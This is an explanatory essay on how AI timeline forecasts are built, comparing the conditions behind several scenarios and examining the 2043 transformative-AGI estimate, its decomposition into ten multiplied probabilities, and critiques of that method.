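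80,000 Hours estimates that if growth in both computing power and the number of researchers slowed dramatically, two years' worth of progress would take five to seven years. The scenario therefore requires either that AGI arrives before these limits take hold, or that by then AI earns enough to pay for more chips and does enough research to make up for the shortage of people. This is one condition that can be met in two ways, and a forecaster who required the second would leave out every future in which AGI arrives in 2028.

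The objection the article takes most seriously is that AI will master well-defined tasks but remain poor at long, ill-defined ones, where nobody can quickly check the answer and reinforcement learning has little feedback to learn from. If coding is half of an engineer's job and AI makes coding ten times faster, the whole job goes only 1.8 times faster. Second Thoughts raises the same doubt about well-rounded ability, so a combined list needs only one entry for both. The article's author gives a very rough 40% chance of transformative AI within the next few years "absent a major pause", so the figure, like the AI Futures dates, leaves out a deliberate slowdown.

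### Scenarios that state their assumptions

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), lists some of the conditions behind its scenarios. It reflects events up to April 2025 and contains five scenarios, each with a list of four baseline assumptions and two alternative endings. The scenarios differ in two main variables. Progress is either fast, because AI automates AI research, or gradual. Control of advanced AI is either centralised, with one dominant developer, or decentralised.

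Two variables with two settings each give only four combinations, so they can't by themselves distinguish all five scenarios. Plateau and Big AI are gradual. In Plateau, developers run short of good training data and smaller models spread widely, while in Big AI a few American companies dominate. Big AI stretches CFG's definition of centralised, since it has five large companies and no single leader. The other three scenarios are fast and differ mainly in what governments do. Governments cooperate after a serious incident in Diplomacy, run rival national projects in Arms race, and help their leading companies move at full speed in Take-off.

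A scenario's stated assumptions are not always necessary conditions. Take-off assumes that AI takes over its own development, that investment in data centers pays off, that governments back their leading companies, and that the race pushes safety work aside. In the story, AI research runs almost without people by 2028. If that is the milestone, the first assumption nearly restates it, so the forecaster would have to break that assumption down further. Government support could speed up progress, but rich companies might reach the milestone without it. Neglect of safety matters only if careful testing would cause developers to miss the 2028 date.

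The figures also need checking. The assumptions for Take-off include training compute growing more than fivefold a year, but the technical appendix starts from 3.5-fold a year and then lowers the rate. Even without the reduction, five years of growth at 3.5-fold multiplies training compute by about 525, compared with 3,125 at fivefold. A forecaster who wanted a condition about training compute would have to choose between the two rates.

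CFG's method is a useful guide to merging conditions. The think tank began with 25 factors that might shape AI's future and kept nine, each worded as a yes-or-no question. It removed upstream factors, which matter mainly through their effect on one of the nine. For example, the main effect of a training data shortage is to prevent AI from automating AI research. It also removed downstream factors, such as job losses, which mostly follow from the others. A forecaster who listed "enough data", "enough chips" and "automated AI research" and gave each its own unconditional probability would count the risk of data and chip shortages twice, because her probability for automated research should already allow for them.

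Nine yes-or-no questions have 512 possible sets of answers. CFG discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten narratives, which it later revised with help from outside experts. Leaving out irrelevant futures is reasonable when choosing stories, but a probability estimate has to include them because they could still happen. For example, CFG dropped futures in which powerful, freely downloadable models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, and it says it didn't drop them for being unlikely. CFG also assigned no likelihoods, so having three fast scenarios out of five doesn't imply a 60% chance of fast progress.

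### Comparing the lists

*Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty*, a forum post, compares *AI 2027* with essays by people who expect a much longer wait. It reduces their disagreement to five questions: which trend to extrapolate, whether AI can improve itself through software alone, how well computing power turns into economic value, whether automating half of essential tasks would set off runaway growth, and how much regulation and supply problems will slow progress. According to the post, optimistic answers to any three put a forecaster's median between 2026 and 2029, and pessimistic answers to any two push it past 2040. These rules conflict when a forecaster gives three optimistic answers and two pessimistic ones, because both then apply.

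The rule fails because it counts all the answers the same way, whether or not the milestone depends on them. Even according to the post, strong regulation could cancel out optimism about everything else, so one pessimistic answer can be enough to make the forecast pessimistic. The question about growth, on the other hand, may not matter, because slow progress in housing and healthcare could hold back a whole economy while AI became superintelligent in a data center. That question belongs on a list of conditions for economic transformation, so the table below leaves it out.

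The milestones in the table are superintelligence by the end of 2027 for *AI 2027*, AGI by 2030 for 80,000 Hours, and almost fully automated AI research by 2028 for Take-off. A condition that appears in two columns may therefore have a different threshold in each.

| Condition | *AI 2027* | 80,000 Hours | CFG's Take-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's abilities spread from code and mathematics to messier work | Yes, to all mental work | Yes, to almost all | Yes, as far as research needs |
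| No major deliberate slowdown or outside shock | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI greatly speeds up AI research | Yes | Only if AGI hasn't arrived before growth in chips and staff slows | Yes |
| Computing power keeps growing fast | Only until coding is automated | Yes, to 2028 or later | Yes |
| AI earns enough to pay for further expansion | Not stated | Only if AGI hasn't arrived before the limits take hold | Yes |
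| People automate coding largely unaided by early 2027 | Yes | No | No |
| AI learns almost everything inside the lab | Yes, merged with the spread of abilities | No | No, it also learns from customers' use |
| Governments actively support the leading companies | No | No | Assumed, but probably unnecessary |

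## Giving each condition a probability: most human work automated by 2043

In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a probability to every condition they thought transformative AGI by 2043 would require, and explained their reasons at length. They arrived at a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by that date, which surprised them too. They were writing for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between 10% and 45%. Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK. Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI with a doctorate in applied physics and several prizes from forecasting competitions.

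Their milestone is hard to reach. The AI must be in wide use by 2043, and the $25 an hour must cover computing, a share of training costs and, for physical jobs, a robot. They meant $25 to be a generous limit, since about 90% of the world's workers earned less. Even so, an AGI that wrote best-selling books and advised presidents would not count if it cost too much to do ordinary jobs.

### The ten conditions

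Each probability in the table assumes that all the conditions above it hold.

| Condition, by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running AGI costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent cheap, capable robots and build them in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
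| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The five technical conditions have a joint probability of 1.1%, and the five conditions about avoiding disruption have a joint probability of 38%. The authors thought nobody could reach 10% overall without assigning unreasonably high probabilities to the conditions, though they considered transformative AGI rather likely by 2100.

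The 60% for algorithms is Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's judgement, informed by four tasks that AI had not mastered by 2023: walking, driving, reading medical scans and simulating a worm. The worm has only 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped all the connections between them. The leaders of one project expected a working simulation by 2014, or 2020 at the latest, but after a decade their simulated worms still could not crawl or eat. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also listed 31 forecasts of when self-driving cars would arrive, the oldest from 1940. They graded 27 as too optimistic and the other four as undecided.

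Other evidence supported a higher probability. Researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, within ten years of starting to train AI on graphics chips, and they had another 20 years to find whatever was still missing. The paper gave a probability of 60% and said that it could not justify 80%.

The 40% for fast learning comes from a comparison with people, who learn most jobs through practice, one attempt after another, over 20 or 30 years. Faster computers would not shorten that by much. In the paper's example, an AI chef can't bake a hundred soufflés one at a time any faster than a human chef can. If AGI had to learn this way and appeared shortly before 2043, the first AI chemists and lawyers would not be ready until about 2073.

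AGI might avoid the wait by practising in simulations, by studying huge numbers of recordings of people at work, or by running many copies that practise at once and pool what they learn. Any of these methods could satisfy the condition, as could one that nobody has thought of. But the method would have to work for nearly every job in the economy, which the authors thought unlikely.

### What it would cost to run

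The 16% for running cost lowers the total more than any other figure. It combines two sets of probabilities, one for how much computing power AGI will need and one for how cheap computing power will become.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders began with a common estimate of the human brain's computing speed. It assumes that the brain has 10¹⁵ synapses, each firing about once a second, and that each firing is one calculation. That gives 10¹⁵ FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second, the usual measure of a computer's speed. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought this was far too low. They multiplied it by 1,000 because one group of researchers had needed about 1,000 artificial neurons to reproduce the behavior of a single real one. They multiplied by another 100 because a neuron can fire about 100 times a second and is computing even when it doesn't fire. The result was 10²⁰ FLOPS, or perhaps ten times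 that.

In 2023 they expected large buyers to pay about $2.50 an hour for an H100, Nvidia's best AI chip, which did about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. One dollar an hour would therefore buy 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that price, an AGI needing as much computing power as a brain would cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour, up to 100,000 times too much.

An AGI might need much less computing power than a brain, or much more. The paper divides the possibilities into ten bands, from 10¹⁶ FLOPS or less up to 10²⁵ or more, and gives each a 10% chance. According to the paper, Nvidia's chips had been improving by about 27% a year in computing power per dollar. Fifteen more years at that rate would bring a 38-fold gain and leave five years to manufacture the chips. The paper assigns a 2% chance to no improvement, 50% to a tenfold gain, 40% to a hundredfold gain, 6% to a thousandfold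 gain, and 2% to a gain of ten thousandfold or more.

The next step is to find, for each band, how much hardware has to improve before AGI costs less than $25 an hour. If AGI needs 10¹⁷ FLOPS, for example, a tenfold gain would lower the cost only to $25, while a hundredfold gain would lower it to $2.50. The chance of a hundredfold gain or better is 40% + 6% + 2% = 48%. The band has a 10% chance, so it adds 10% × 48% = 4.8% to the total.

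| Computing power AGI needs | Chance of that need | Hardware gain required | Chance of that gain or better | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOPS or less | 10% | 10-fold | 98% | 9.8% |
| 10¹⁷ | 10% | 100-fold | 48% | 4.8% |
| 10¹⁸ | 10% | 1,000-fold | 8% | 0.8% |
| 10¹⁹ | 10% | 10,000-fold | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10²⁰ or more | 60% | Greater still | Not counted | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | | 15.6% |

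The authors rounded 15.6% to 16%. Multiplying the two chances in each row is right only if they are independent.

The bands are also coarse. If hardware progress falls one step short of what the table requires, the price in each row is almost exactly $25. These borderline cases have a combined probability of another 10%, and counting them would raise the 16% to about 26% and the final 0.4% to about 0.6%. Leaving them out is reasonable, though, because spending the whole $25 on computing would leave nothing for training or a robot.

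A replacement for the silicon transistor could make all these prices obsolete, so the authors split that possibility into conditions too. They gave a 20% chance that somebody invents a better device by about 2035, a 5% chance that it is then more than ten times better, and a 30% chance that factories can make enough of it in time. Multiplying these gives 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.3%, which is too small to affect the 16%.

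### Robots, chips and electricity

The robot condition also has a price limit. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders supposed that $10 of the $25 an hour went on the robot and $15 on computing. A robot that worked for 20,000 hours before wearing out could then cost $200,000. Boston Dynamics was selling its four-legged Spot for $75,000, and Tesla hoped to sell a humanoid robot for as little as $20,000, so the price seemed within reach. Making enough robots seemed harder. Doing the physical part of a tenth of the world's work would take about 40 million new robots a year, and Boston Dynamics was still assembling its robots by hand. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave this condition 60%, and told readers who thought AGI could be transformative without robots to use 100%.

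Chip factories cut chips from silicon discs called wafers, and in 2023 Nvidia's AI chips took about 20,000 wafers a year. The paper estimated that training AGI and running enough of it to do a tenth of the world's work would take between 300,000 and 1 billion wafers, even with chips 100 times better than the H100. It considered seven levels of need, all equally likely, and estimated the chance of meeting each one. If AGI needed 1 million wafers and ten large power stations, the chance of having enough wafers was 90% and the chance of having enough power stations was 95%, or 86% for both. The chance of both fell to 34% at 10 million wafers and 100 power stations, and to 3% at 100 million wafers and 1,000 power stations. The average over all seven levels was 46%.

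The average chance of enough wafers was 51%, and the average chance of enough electricity was 57%. The two conditions are correlated because an AGI that needs few chips also needs little electricity. The chance of meeting both was therefore 46%, higher than the 29% that comes from multiplying the two averages. Given enough wafers, the chance of enough electricity was about 90% (0.46 ÷ 0.51). Using 57% instead would have lowered the final estimate from 0.40% to 0.25%.

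### War, pandemics and other disruptions

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance that regulation would not derail AI at 70%. They thought its economic benefits would probably prevail, although governments have held back other technologies, including human cloning and, in many places, nuclear power. They put the chance of avoiding a delay caused by AI itself at 90%. Such a delay could happen if an early AGI, brilliant but still too expensive to be transformative, warned people that going further was dangerous and they listened.

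If a severe depression comes once every 200 years, there is about a 10% chance of one in any 20 years. The paper gives such a depression a 50% chance of delaying transformative AGI beyond 2043. The chance of derailment by a depression is therefore 0.10 × 0.50 = 5%, which leaves a 95% chance of avoiding that derailment.

The figure for war has the same form:

P(war does not derail progress) = 1 − 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.70

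Read in the same way, this means a 40% chance of a severe war and a 75% chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI past the deadline. Derailment requires both, so AGI stays on schedule if the world avoids war or if a war causes no serious delay. Multiplying the opposite chances, 0.60 × 0.25 = 15%, would be a mistake because it treats both of these as necessary when either is enough.

War could delay transformative AGI more than a depression could, because so much of the chip industry is in Taiwan. A Chinese invasion might shut down most AI chip production through sanctions alone, even without a wider war. A delay of only a few years could be enough to miss 2043, because the authors thought that transformative AGI, if it arrived by then at all, would probably arrive in the last five years.

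Pandemics need a different calculation. The authors distinguished natural pandemics from engineered ones, and a 95% chance of escaping derailment by each would give 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, or about 90%. Multiplying the chances of escape is correct here because either kind of pandemic could cause the delay by itself.

Readers may find it gloomy to allow for so many disasters. The paper's answer is that a once-in-a-century event has an 18% chance of happening in 20 years (1 − 0.99²⁰). For five independent events of this kind, the chance of at least one is 63%.

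### What conditioning changed

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the probability of each condition by trying to imagine a world in which the earlier ones already held. This raised some of their estimates and lowered others.

It made them more optimistic about chips and electricity. If AGI can do most jobs for less than $25 an hour, investors have a strong reason to pay for new factories and power stations. AGI is also likely to need less computing power, since it could hardly be so cheap otherwise. In the running-cost table, the two lowest bands make up 20% of all futures but 94% of those in which the price falls below $25.

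It made them more pessimistic about regulation, because cheap and capable AI would give workers and governments reasons to intervene, as in the programming example. They expected the risk of natural pandemics to fall and the risk of engineered ones to rise. They also became more pessimistic about war, and asked readers to imagine being Russia when the United States invents AGI. Russia's exports, army and standing in the world might all soon be worth much less, and its leaders would be more tempted to lash out.

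As an invented example, suppose a forecaster judged the risks of regulation and war by today's conditions and put the chances of avoiding derailment at 90% and 85%, instead of 70% for each. The total would rise from 0.40% to 0.62%. If she also judged chips and electricity by today's conditions, and gave them 20% instead of 46%, her mistakes would partly cancel out by luck and the total would fall to 0.27%.

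### When splitting an estimate makes it better

Even with careful conditioning, multiplying ten guesses together may be no better than guessing the whole directly. Some experimental evidence bears on this, though it concerns quantities rather than the chances of future events. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, recruited 280 people through a student newspaper at the University of Oregon and collected 1,078 estimates on ten problems. They randomly assigned people to estimate a quantity directly or to estimate several parts of it, which were then multiplied. Six of the quantities were in the millions or billions, such as annual car accidents in the United States, and the other four were small, such as the number of American presidents.

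Each error is a ratio, so an answer twice or half the true value has an error of 2. Splitting reduced the average error on five of the six large quantities, although two of those gains were small enough to be chance. For car accidents, the error fell from 93 to 1.9. Splitting made three of the four estimates of small quantities worse. The error for the number of Argentines who moved to the United States each year rose from 4.9 to 47.

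MacGregor and Armstrong report a typical gain of about 20-fold on large quantities, but they calculated it by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios gives a median improvement of about fourfold. On small quantities, the median error became about 1.5 times as large.

Splitting a question helps when the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. The parts of the Argentine question were not easier, because people disagreed as widely about each part as about the answer. Before splitting a condition, a forecaster should therefore check whether she knows more about its parts than about the whole condition.

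On this evidence, splitting looks most promising for the 2043 conditions that involve huge, unfamiliar quantities. Few people have a sense of how many wafers AGI would use, but they can look up how many chips come from a wafer. Running cost is a mixed case because there are decades of data on hardware prices, but the forecast spreads its estimate of the computing power AGI would need evenly over ten bands because its authors knew so little about it. For a condition such as regulation, an expert might do as well judging it directly as splitting it into countries and types of law.

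Errors in the parts can cancel out if some estimates are too high and others too low, but they compound if they all run in the same direction. MacGregor and Armstrong point out that two parts that are each 20% too high make the product 44% too high. Underestimates compound too. Suppose that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were slightly too pessimistic about technology in general, and that each of their five technical estimates was 20% too low. The 60% figures should then have been 75%, the 40% should have been 50%, and so on. A shared bias like this is easy to miss because each correction looks modest, but correcting all five would triple the final estimate to 1.2%.

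A longer calculation is no reason to be more confident in the answer. In the experiment, people who estimated quantities directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, and those who estimated the parts expected 33%. In both groups, only about one answer in ten was that close.

### How the wording changes the numbers

How a forecaster divides up the possibilities can also change her probabilities, even if she learns nothing new. To explain this, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Naming the separate ways an event could happen, which Tversky and Koehler called unpacking, makes it seem more likely, while unpacking the alternative makes it seem less likely.

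*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) tested the theory on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Each doctor considered the case of a young woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had three more diagnoses on their list, including appendicitis. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. Those with the long list gave an average total of 69% to the three added diagnoses and "none of the above", which together cover the same possibilities. The average for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

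The 2043 list divides some possibilities into more entries than others. Disruption has five entries, for regulation, AI-caused delay, war, pandemics and depressions, which together imply a 62% chance that something derails progress. The many ways researchers might invent the right algorithms share one entry. *Support Theory* suggests that such a list will tend to give a lower overall probability of automation than one that lists the routes to success separately and groups the disruptions together.

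That does not make the lower total wrong. Unpacking can remind people of things they had forgotten, and a doctor who forgets to consider appendicitis is making a mistake. But it can also draw too much attention to whatever the question names. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 52 experienced doctors in Tel Aviv about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each doctor judged the probability of only one of four outcomes: dying in hospital, dying within a year of leaving, living for one to ten years, or living longer than that. Their average answers of 14%, 26%, 55% and 69% added up to 164%. Exactly one of the four outcomes had to happen, so at least one of those averages was too high.

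AI timeline forecasts are prone to the same mistake because they can easily be divided into periods. If one group estimates the chance that AGI arrives before 2030, another the chance that it arrives in the 2030s, and a third the chance that it arrives later or never, their answers may well add up to more than 100%. It is safer to have each forecaster divide 100% among all the periods.

Asking for the probability of the opposite outcome does not reveal the problem. When Redelmeier and colleagues gave the heart attack case to 149 medical students, half estimated the chance that the patient would survive his hospital stay, and half the chance that he would die during it. The average estimates were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. So a forecaster who gives a condition a 40% chance of holding and a 60% chance of failing has shown only that her two answers are consistent. Either estimate could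 still change if she listed the ways that outcome could happen. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail.

*Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) found in six studies that unpacking can also make an event seem less likely, especially when people already have the details in mind. The longer description is harder to take in, and people treat that difficulty as a sign that the event is improbable. A specialist who thinks about Taiwan every day might therefore give war a lower probability after reading a detailed list of how it could start, while the same list might make someone else more worried.

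The direction of the effect is hard to predict, so anyone reusing the 2043 list would benefit from measuring it. One group of forecasters could give a single probability that anything derails progress, while another judges the five disruptions one by one. If the first group said 40% and the second group's answers implied 62%, as the 2023 figures do, asking one question instead of five would by itself raise the final estimate from 0.40% to 0.64%. The same test could be applied to the 60% for algorithms, with one group judging the condition as it stands and another separately judging larger versions of current systems, entirely new designs, and methods that AI itself discovers.

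## Working out how much optimism a date requires

Anyone who thinks 0.4% is too low for 2043 has to raise some of the ten probabilities. To find out by how much before arguing about any of them, they can start with the total they want to defend and work back to the probabilities that would produce it, which are the date's required optimism.

The simplest version gives every condition the same probability, p. With n conditions the joint probability is pⁿ, and setting that equal to the target P gives:

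p = P^(1/n)

With ten conditions, each one needs a probability of 79%, or 0.10^(1/10), for the total to reach 10%, the bottom of the contest judges' range. Reaching 45%, the top of their range, requires 92% for each condition, while 50% requires 93% and 90% requires 99%. The figures that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders chose multiply to the same total as ten conditions at 58%. Raising every condition from 58% to 79% makes the milestone 25 times as likely, so two people can give fairly similar probabilities for each condition and still give very different odds of meeting the date.

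Few critics reject every figure on a list. If a forecaster accepts some of them, and those multiply to Q, each of the m remaining conditions needs a probability of (P/Q)^(1/m) for the total to be P. For example, if she accepts the five figures for avoiding disruption, which multiply to 38%, she needs 77% for each technical condition to reach 10%. She can't reach 50%, because even certainty about the technology would leave her at 38%. If she accepts only the 16% for running cost, she needs 95% for each of the other nine conditions to reach 10%, and she can't go above 16%.

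### Why the number of conditions matters so much

The equal probability is easy to calculate and easy to misuse, because it depends heavily on how many entries the list has:

| Target | 5 conditions | 10 conditions | 20 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% each | 79% each | 89% each |
| 50% | 87% each | 93% each | 97% each |
| 90% | 98% each | 99% each | 99.5% each |

A forecaster can increase the number of conditions without learning anything about AI. If she splits each of five conditions into two equally likely parts, the probability for each rises from 63% to 79%, since 0.79 × 0.79 is about 0.63. Being 79% sure of each of the ten conditions is the same belief as being 63% sure of each of the five, though it sounds like much more to ask. Anyone can therefore make a date look more demanding by splitting its conditions further.

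The 2043 list shows how misleading equal probabilities can be. For a total of 10%, each of the ten conditions needs 79%, which gives the five disruption conditions a joint probability of 32%. The paper's figure for those five was 38%, which seems optimistic enough. But if the five are merged into a single condition, that nothing derails progress, the list has six entries, each needs 68%, and the same 38% looks much too pessimistic. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note in an appendix that a forecaster's starting guesses also shift with how the possible outcomes are counted.

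Reliability engineers use the same formula to set targets for the parts of a machine that works only if every part works. *Assessment of Reliability Allocation Methods for Electronic Systems* (2025), a review article, gives the example of a device with three such parts and a 90% target for surviving its one-year warranty, which requires 96.55% from each part. The review objects that an equal split ignores how hard each target is to meet. A phone's screen, battery and main circuit board fail in different ways and at different rates, so there is little reason to expect the same reliability from all three. Similarly, an equal split of 79% is lower than the probability the forecasters already gave to avoiding derailment by a depression, and about five times the probability they gave to the running-cost condition.

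### Each condition's share of the total

A better measure uses logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The quantity −ln P, the natural logarithm of a probability with its sign reversed, is 0 for a certainty, 0.69 for an even chance and 2.30 for a 10% chance. Because

−ln P = −ln p₁ − ln p₂ − … − ln pₙ

each condition contributes its own amount to the total, and dividing that amount by the total gives the condition's share. For the 2043 estimate, the total is 5.52. Running cost contributes 1.83 of this, or about a third.

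Merging or splitting other entries doesn't change a condition's share. The disruption conditions together make up 18% of the total whether they are listed as one entry or five.

Engineers use a version of this called the ARINC method, after Aeronautical Radio, Incorporated. It divides a machine's permitted failure rate among its parts in proportion to their existing failure rates. If a part fails at a constant rate λ, its chance of surviving for a time T is e^(−λT), and −ln of that chance is λT. A part's share of the failure rate is therefore its share of −ln P.

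The method raises the probabilities of the initially least likely conditions the most. For a target probability P, a condition with share w needs a probability of P^w. Running cost has a share of 0.33, so it needs a probability of 0.10^0.33, or 47%, for the whole forecast to reach 10%.

| Condition | 2043 estimate | Share of −ln P | Needed for 10% | Needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost | 16% | 33% | 47% | 79% |
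| Fast learning | 40% | 17% | 68% | 89% |
| Chips and electricity | 46% | 14% | 72% | 91% |
| Algorithms | 60% | 9% | 81% | 94% |
| Robots | 60% | 9% | 81% | 94% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 6% | 86% | 96% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 6% | 86% | 96% |
| No delay caused by AI | 90% | 2% | 96% | 99% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 2% | 96% | 99% |
| No derailment by depressions | 95% | 1% | 98% | 99% |

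The last two columns describe someone who is proportionally more optimistic than the authors about everything. Real optimists usually have a particular reason, such as a belief that AI will need far less computing power than a brain, so they would raise one or two figures a lot and leave the rest unchanged. Cruz (2016), in the NASA report *Applicability and Limitations of Reliability Allocation Methods*, warns that engineers who apply these methods without understanding the assumptions can get unrealistic results, and forecasters should be equally careful.

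The shares show which disagreements affect the total most. If running cost were certain to fall far enough, the total would rise from 0.4% to 2.5%. Ruling out a derailment by depression would raise it only to 0.42%. No single condition is enough to reach 10%. Certainty about the two with the largest shares, running cost and fast learning, would raise the total to 6.2%, and adding certainty about chips and electricity would raise it to 13.6%.

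A large share doesn't mean that the figure behind it is wrong, and the shares of linked conditions also depend on the order in which they are listed. For example, the 46% for chips and electricity covers two linked conditions, enough wafers (51%) and enough electricity (57%). If wafers are listed first, they account for 87% of the pair's contribution, because electricity is nearly assured once there are enough wafers. If electricity is listed first, wafers account for only 28%. The pair's combined share is 14% in either order, so the combined share is safer to quote.

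### Three more optimistic versions of the 2043 estimate

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe three ways of making their own list more optimistic, and offer them as evidence that high probabilities are hard to support. Multiplied out, they give:

- **Software solved, no disruption: 4.4%.** Algorithms, fast learning and all five disruption conditions become certain. Running cost, robots, and chips and electricity keep their original figures, so the total is 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46.
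- **Hardware nearly solved: 7.2%.** Robots become certain, as do chips and electricity, and running cost rises from 16% to 80%. Algorithms, fast learning and the disruption conditions stay as they were, which gives 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.80 × 0.38.
- **Technology twice as likely, no deliberate delay: 14%.** Each technical figure doubles, up to a limit of 100%. Algorithms and robots become certain, fast learning rises to 80%, running cost to 32%, and chips and electricity to 92%. Regulation and AI itself no longer cause delays, but war, pandemics and depressions still might, with a 60% chance of escaping all three. The total is 0.80 × 0.32 × 0.92 × 0.60.

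Seven of the ten conditions are certain in the software version, but its total probability is still below the judges' range. Most of the shortfall comes from running cost, which was left at 16%, so the total could not exceed 16% whatever the other values were. Running cost also accounts for 58% of the remaining −ln P in the version with doubled figures.

The software and hardware versions also each leave unchanged the conditions that the other relaxes. Somebody who accepted both sets of changes would have nine certain conditions and one at 80%, for a total of 80%. Accepting both could be reasonable, because better algorithms could let AGI run on fewer chips, which would make it cheaper and reduce the number of new factories it needed. A single advance might therefore justify several of the changes. The tests show that optimism about software alone, or hardware alone, isn't enough to reach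 10%, but they are much weaker evidence against the forecast of someone who is optimistic about both for the same reason.

### An implausible date or a badly built list

When a date requires a probability of 90% or more for every condition, the date may be implausible, or the list may be badly built, with conditions that the milestone doesn't need or with important routes left out. The multiplication is the same in both cases, so the forecaster needs other evidence to tell them apart. Much of that evidence came up in the comments on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the paper, where the authors replied to many of their critics.

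One commenter said that two of the conditions, fast learning and a massive expansion of chips and power, weren't necessary. An author replied that neither was guaranteed, so it helped to give them probabilities. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because a condition can be very uncertain without being necessary for the milestone. But removing both conditions only raises the overall probability from 0.4% to 2.2%, so a reader could accept the objection entirely and still think 10% is much too high. This calculation is worth doing before debating whether a condition is necessary.

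A more damaging complaint was that the conditions trade off against one another. The commenter who made it compared the estimate to asking whether the sum of five random quantities will be above average. Each quantity has an even chance of being above its own average, so there is a 1/2⁵ chance, or about 3%, that all five will be. But the sum has an even chance of being above average, because a big surplus in one quantity can make up for shortfalls in the others. AI could work the same way, with excellent software making up for mediocre chips.

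The authors replied that they had used conditional probabilities. The commenter correctly pointed out that this doesn't help, because the all-five question is the wrong one however carefully anyone answers it. He withdrew part of the criticism, since the running-cost figure already accounts for the trade-off between chip prices and the amount of computing an AGI needs. The criticism still applies to trade-offs between separate entries, such as AI quality and robot quality, since a very capable AI might manage with clumsy robot bodies.

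The same commenter declined to give his own probabilities because he couldn't tell what some of the conditions meant. He asked how good the robots had to be, and whether "algorithms for AGI" meant algorithms that would work with any amount of computing power or with a realistic amount. An author explained that it meant a realistic amount of time and computing, and that the technical figures were all estimated on the assumption that nothing strange happened in the world. The disruption figures then corrected for that assumption. Required optimism has no clear meaning until people agree on what the conditions mean. If one reader thinks a condition is nearly met and another thinks it is decades away, asking both whether they could believe 79% won't reveal much about the date.

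Routes that bypass the list can matter even more. Another commenter noticed that the list included five extreme events that might slow AI down and none that might speed it up. He suggested adding an international race, an expensive early AGI that makes key scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that pours money into AI. He gave each a 5% chance of bringing about transformative AGI by 2043 in a world that would otherwise miss the date. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, and the overall probability also comes to about 14%, more than 30 times the original. At 1% each, the overall probability would still be about 3%.

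He conceded that events that cause delays are more common than events that put a late timeline back on course. If the authors' technical figures are right, worlds on course for 2043 are only just on course, while the others often miss it by decades. Even so, one of the authors called it very reasonable to include such events and agreed that the result would be much higher. When the total is 0.4%, omitted routes with a combined probability of 0.4% would double it. The smaller the product, the less a forecaster should trust it as an estimate of the milestone's probability, unless she has looked hard for routes that bypass the listed conditions.

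Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' best defence of their list is that it doesn't always give a tiny answer. They got 41% when they applied the same conditions to 2100, which is equivalent to 91% for each condition. This suggests that the 2043 figure is low largely because the date is so near. But the comparison can't rule out an unnecessary condition or a missing route, either of which would make both totals too low. A better list might have given 60% for 2100 instead of 41%.

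The method can also be checked against past events. If lists like this one regularly gave tiny probabilities to things that then happened, the method would be at fault. Commenters on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* had few examples to go on. One mentioned that businesses often predict sales by multiplying the shares of customers who get through each step towards a purchase, and that this works fairly well. But a business can estimate those shares from thousands of earlier customers, while AGI forecasters have no earlier cases of AGI to use.

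Since running cost has the largest share, evidence about it is especially valuable. A commenter argued that self-driving cars already cast doubt on the brain estimate behind it, 10²⁰ FLOPS or more, because they run on roughly 10¹⁴. If driving uses even 1% of the brain, the estimate implies that it takes at least 10¹⁸ FLOPS, 10,000 times what the cars use. One of the paper's authors thought this was an excellent argument but wasn't persuaded. The cars still coped badly with snow, unmapped roads and crowded parking lots, and he thought that matching people in those conditions might take far more computing power. But he said he could easily be persuaded to lower the brain estimate somewhat, and that lowering it by a factor of 10 to 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16%. That would bring the overall total to between 0.65% and 0.9%, so this correction alone is also too small to justify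 a forecast of 10%.

He also named some results that would change his forecast by 2030. Self-driving taxis that could quickly learn the roads and rules of new countries would be a strong reason to raise it, and taxis that still struggled with crowded parking lots would be a reason to lower it. If self-driving taxis were widespread in the United States but rare elsewhere, he would leave it unchanged. These results would mostly test the probabilities, especially the 40% for fast learning. To test whether the listed conditions are necessary, a forecaster should look for work that AI takes over while one of them is still unmet. If AI did most of the world's legal and accounting work for under $25 an hour, and chip production had barely grown, she would have good reason to doubt that transformative AGI needed a massive expansion of chips.

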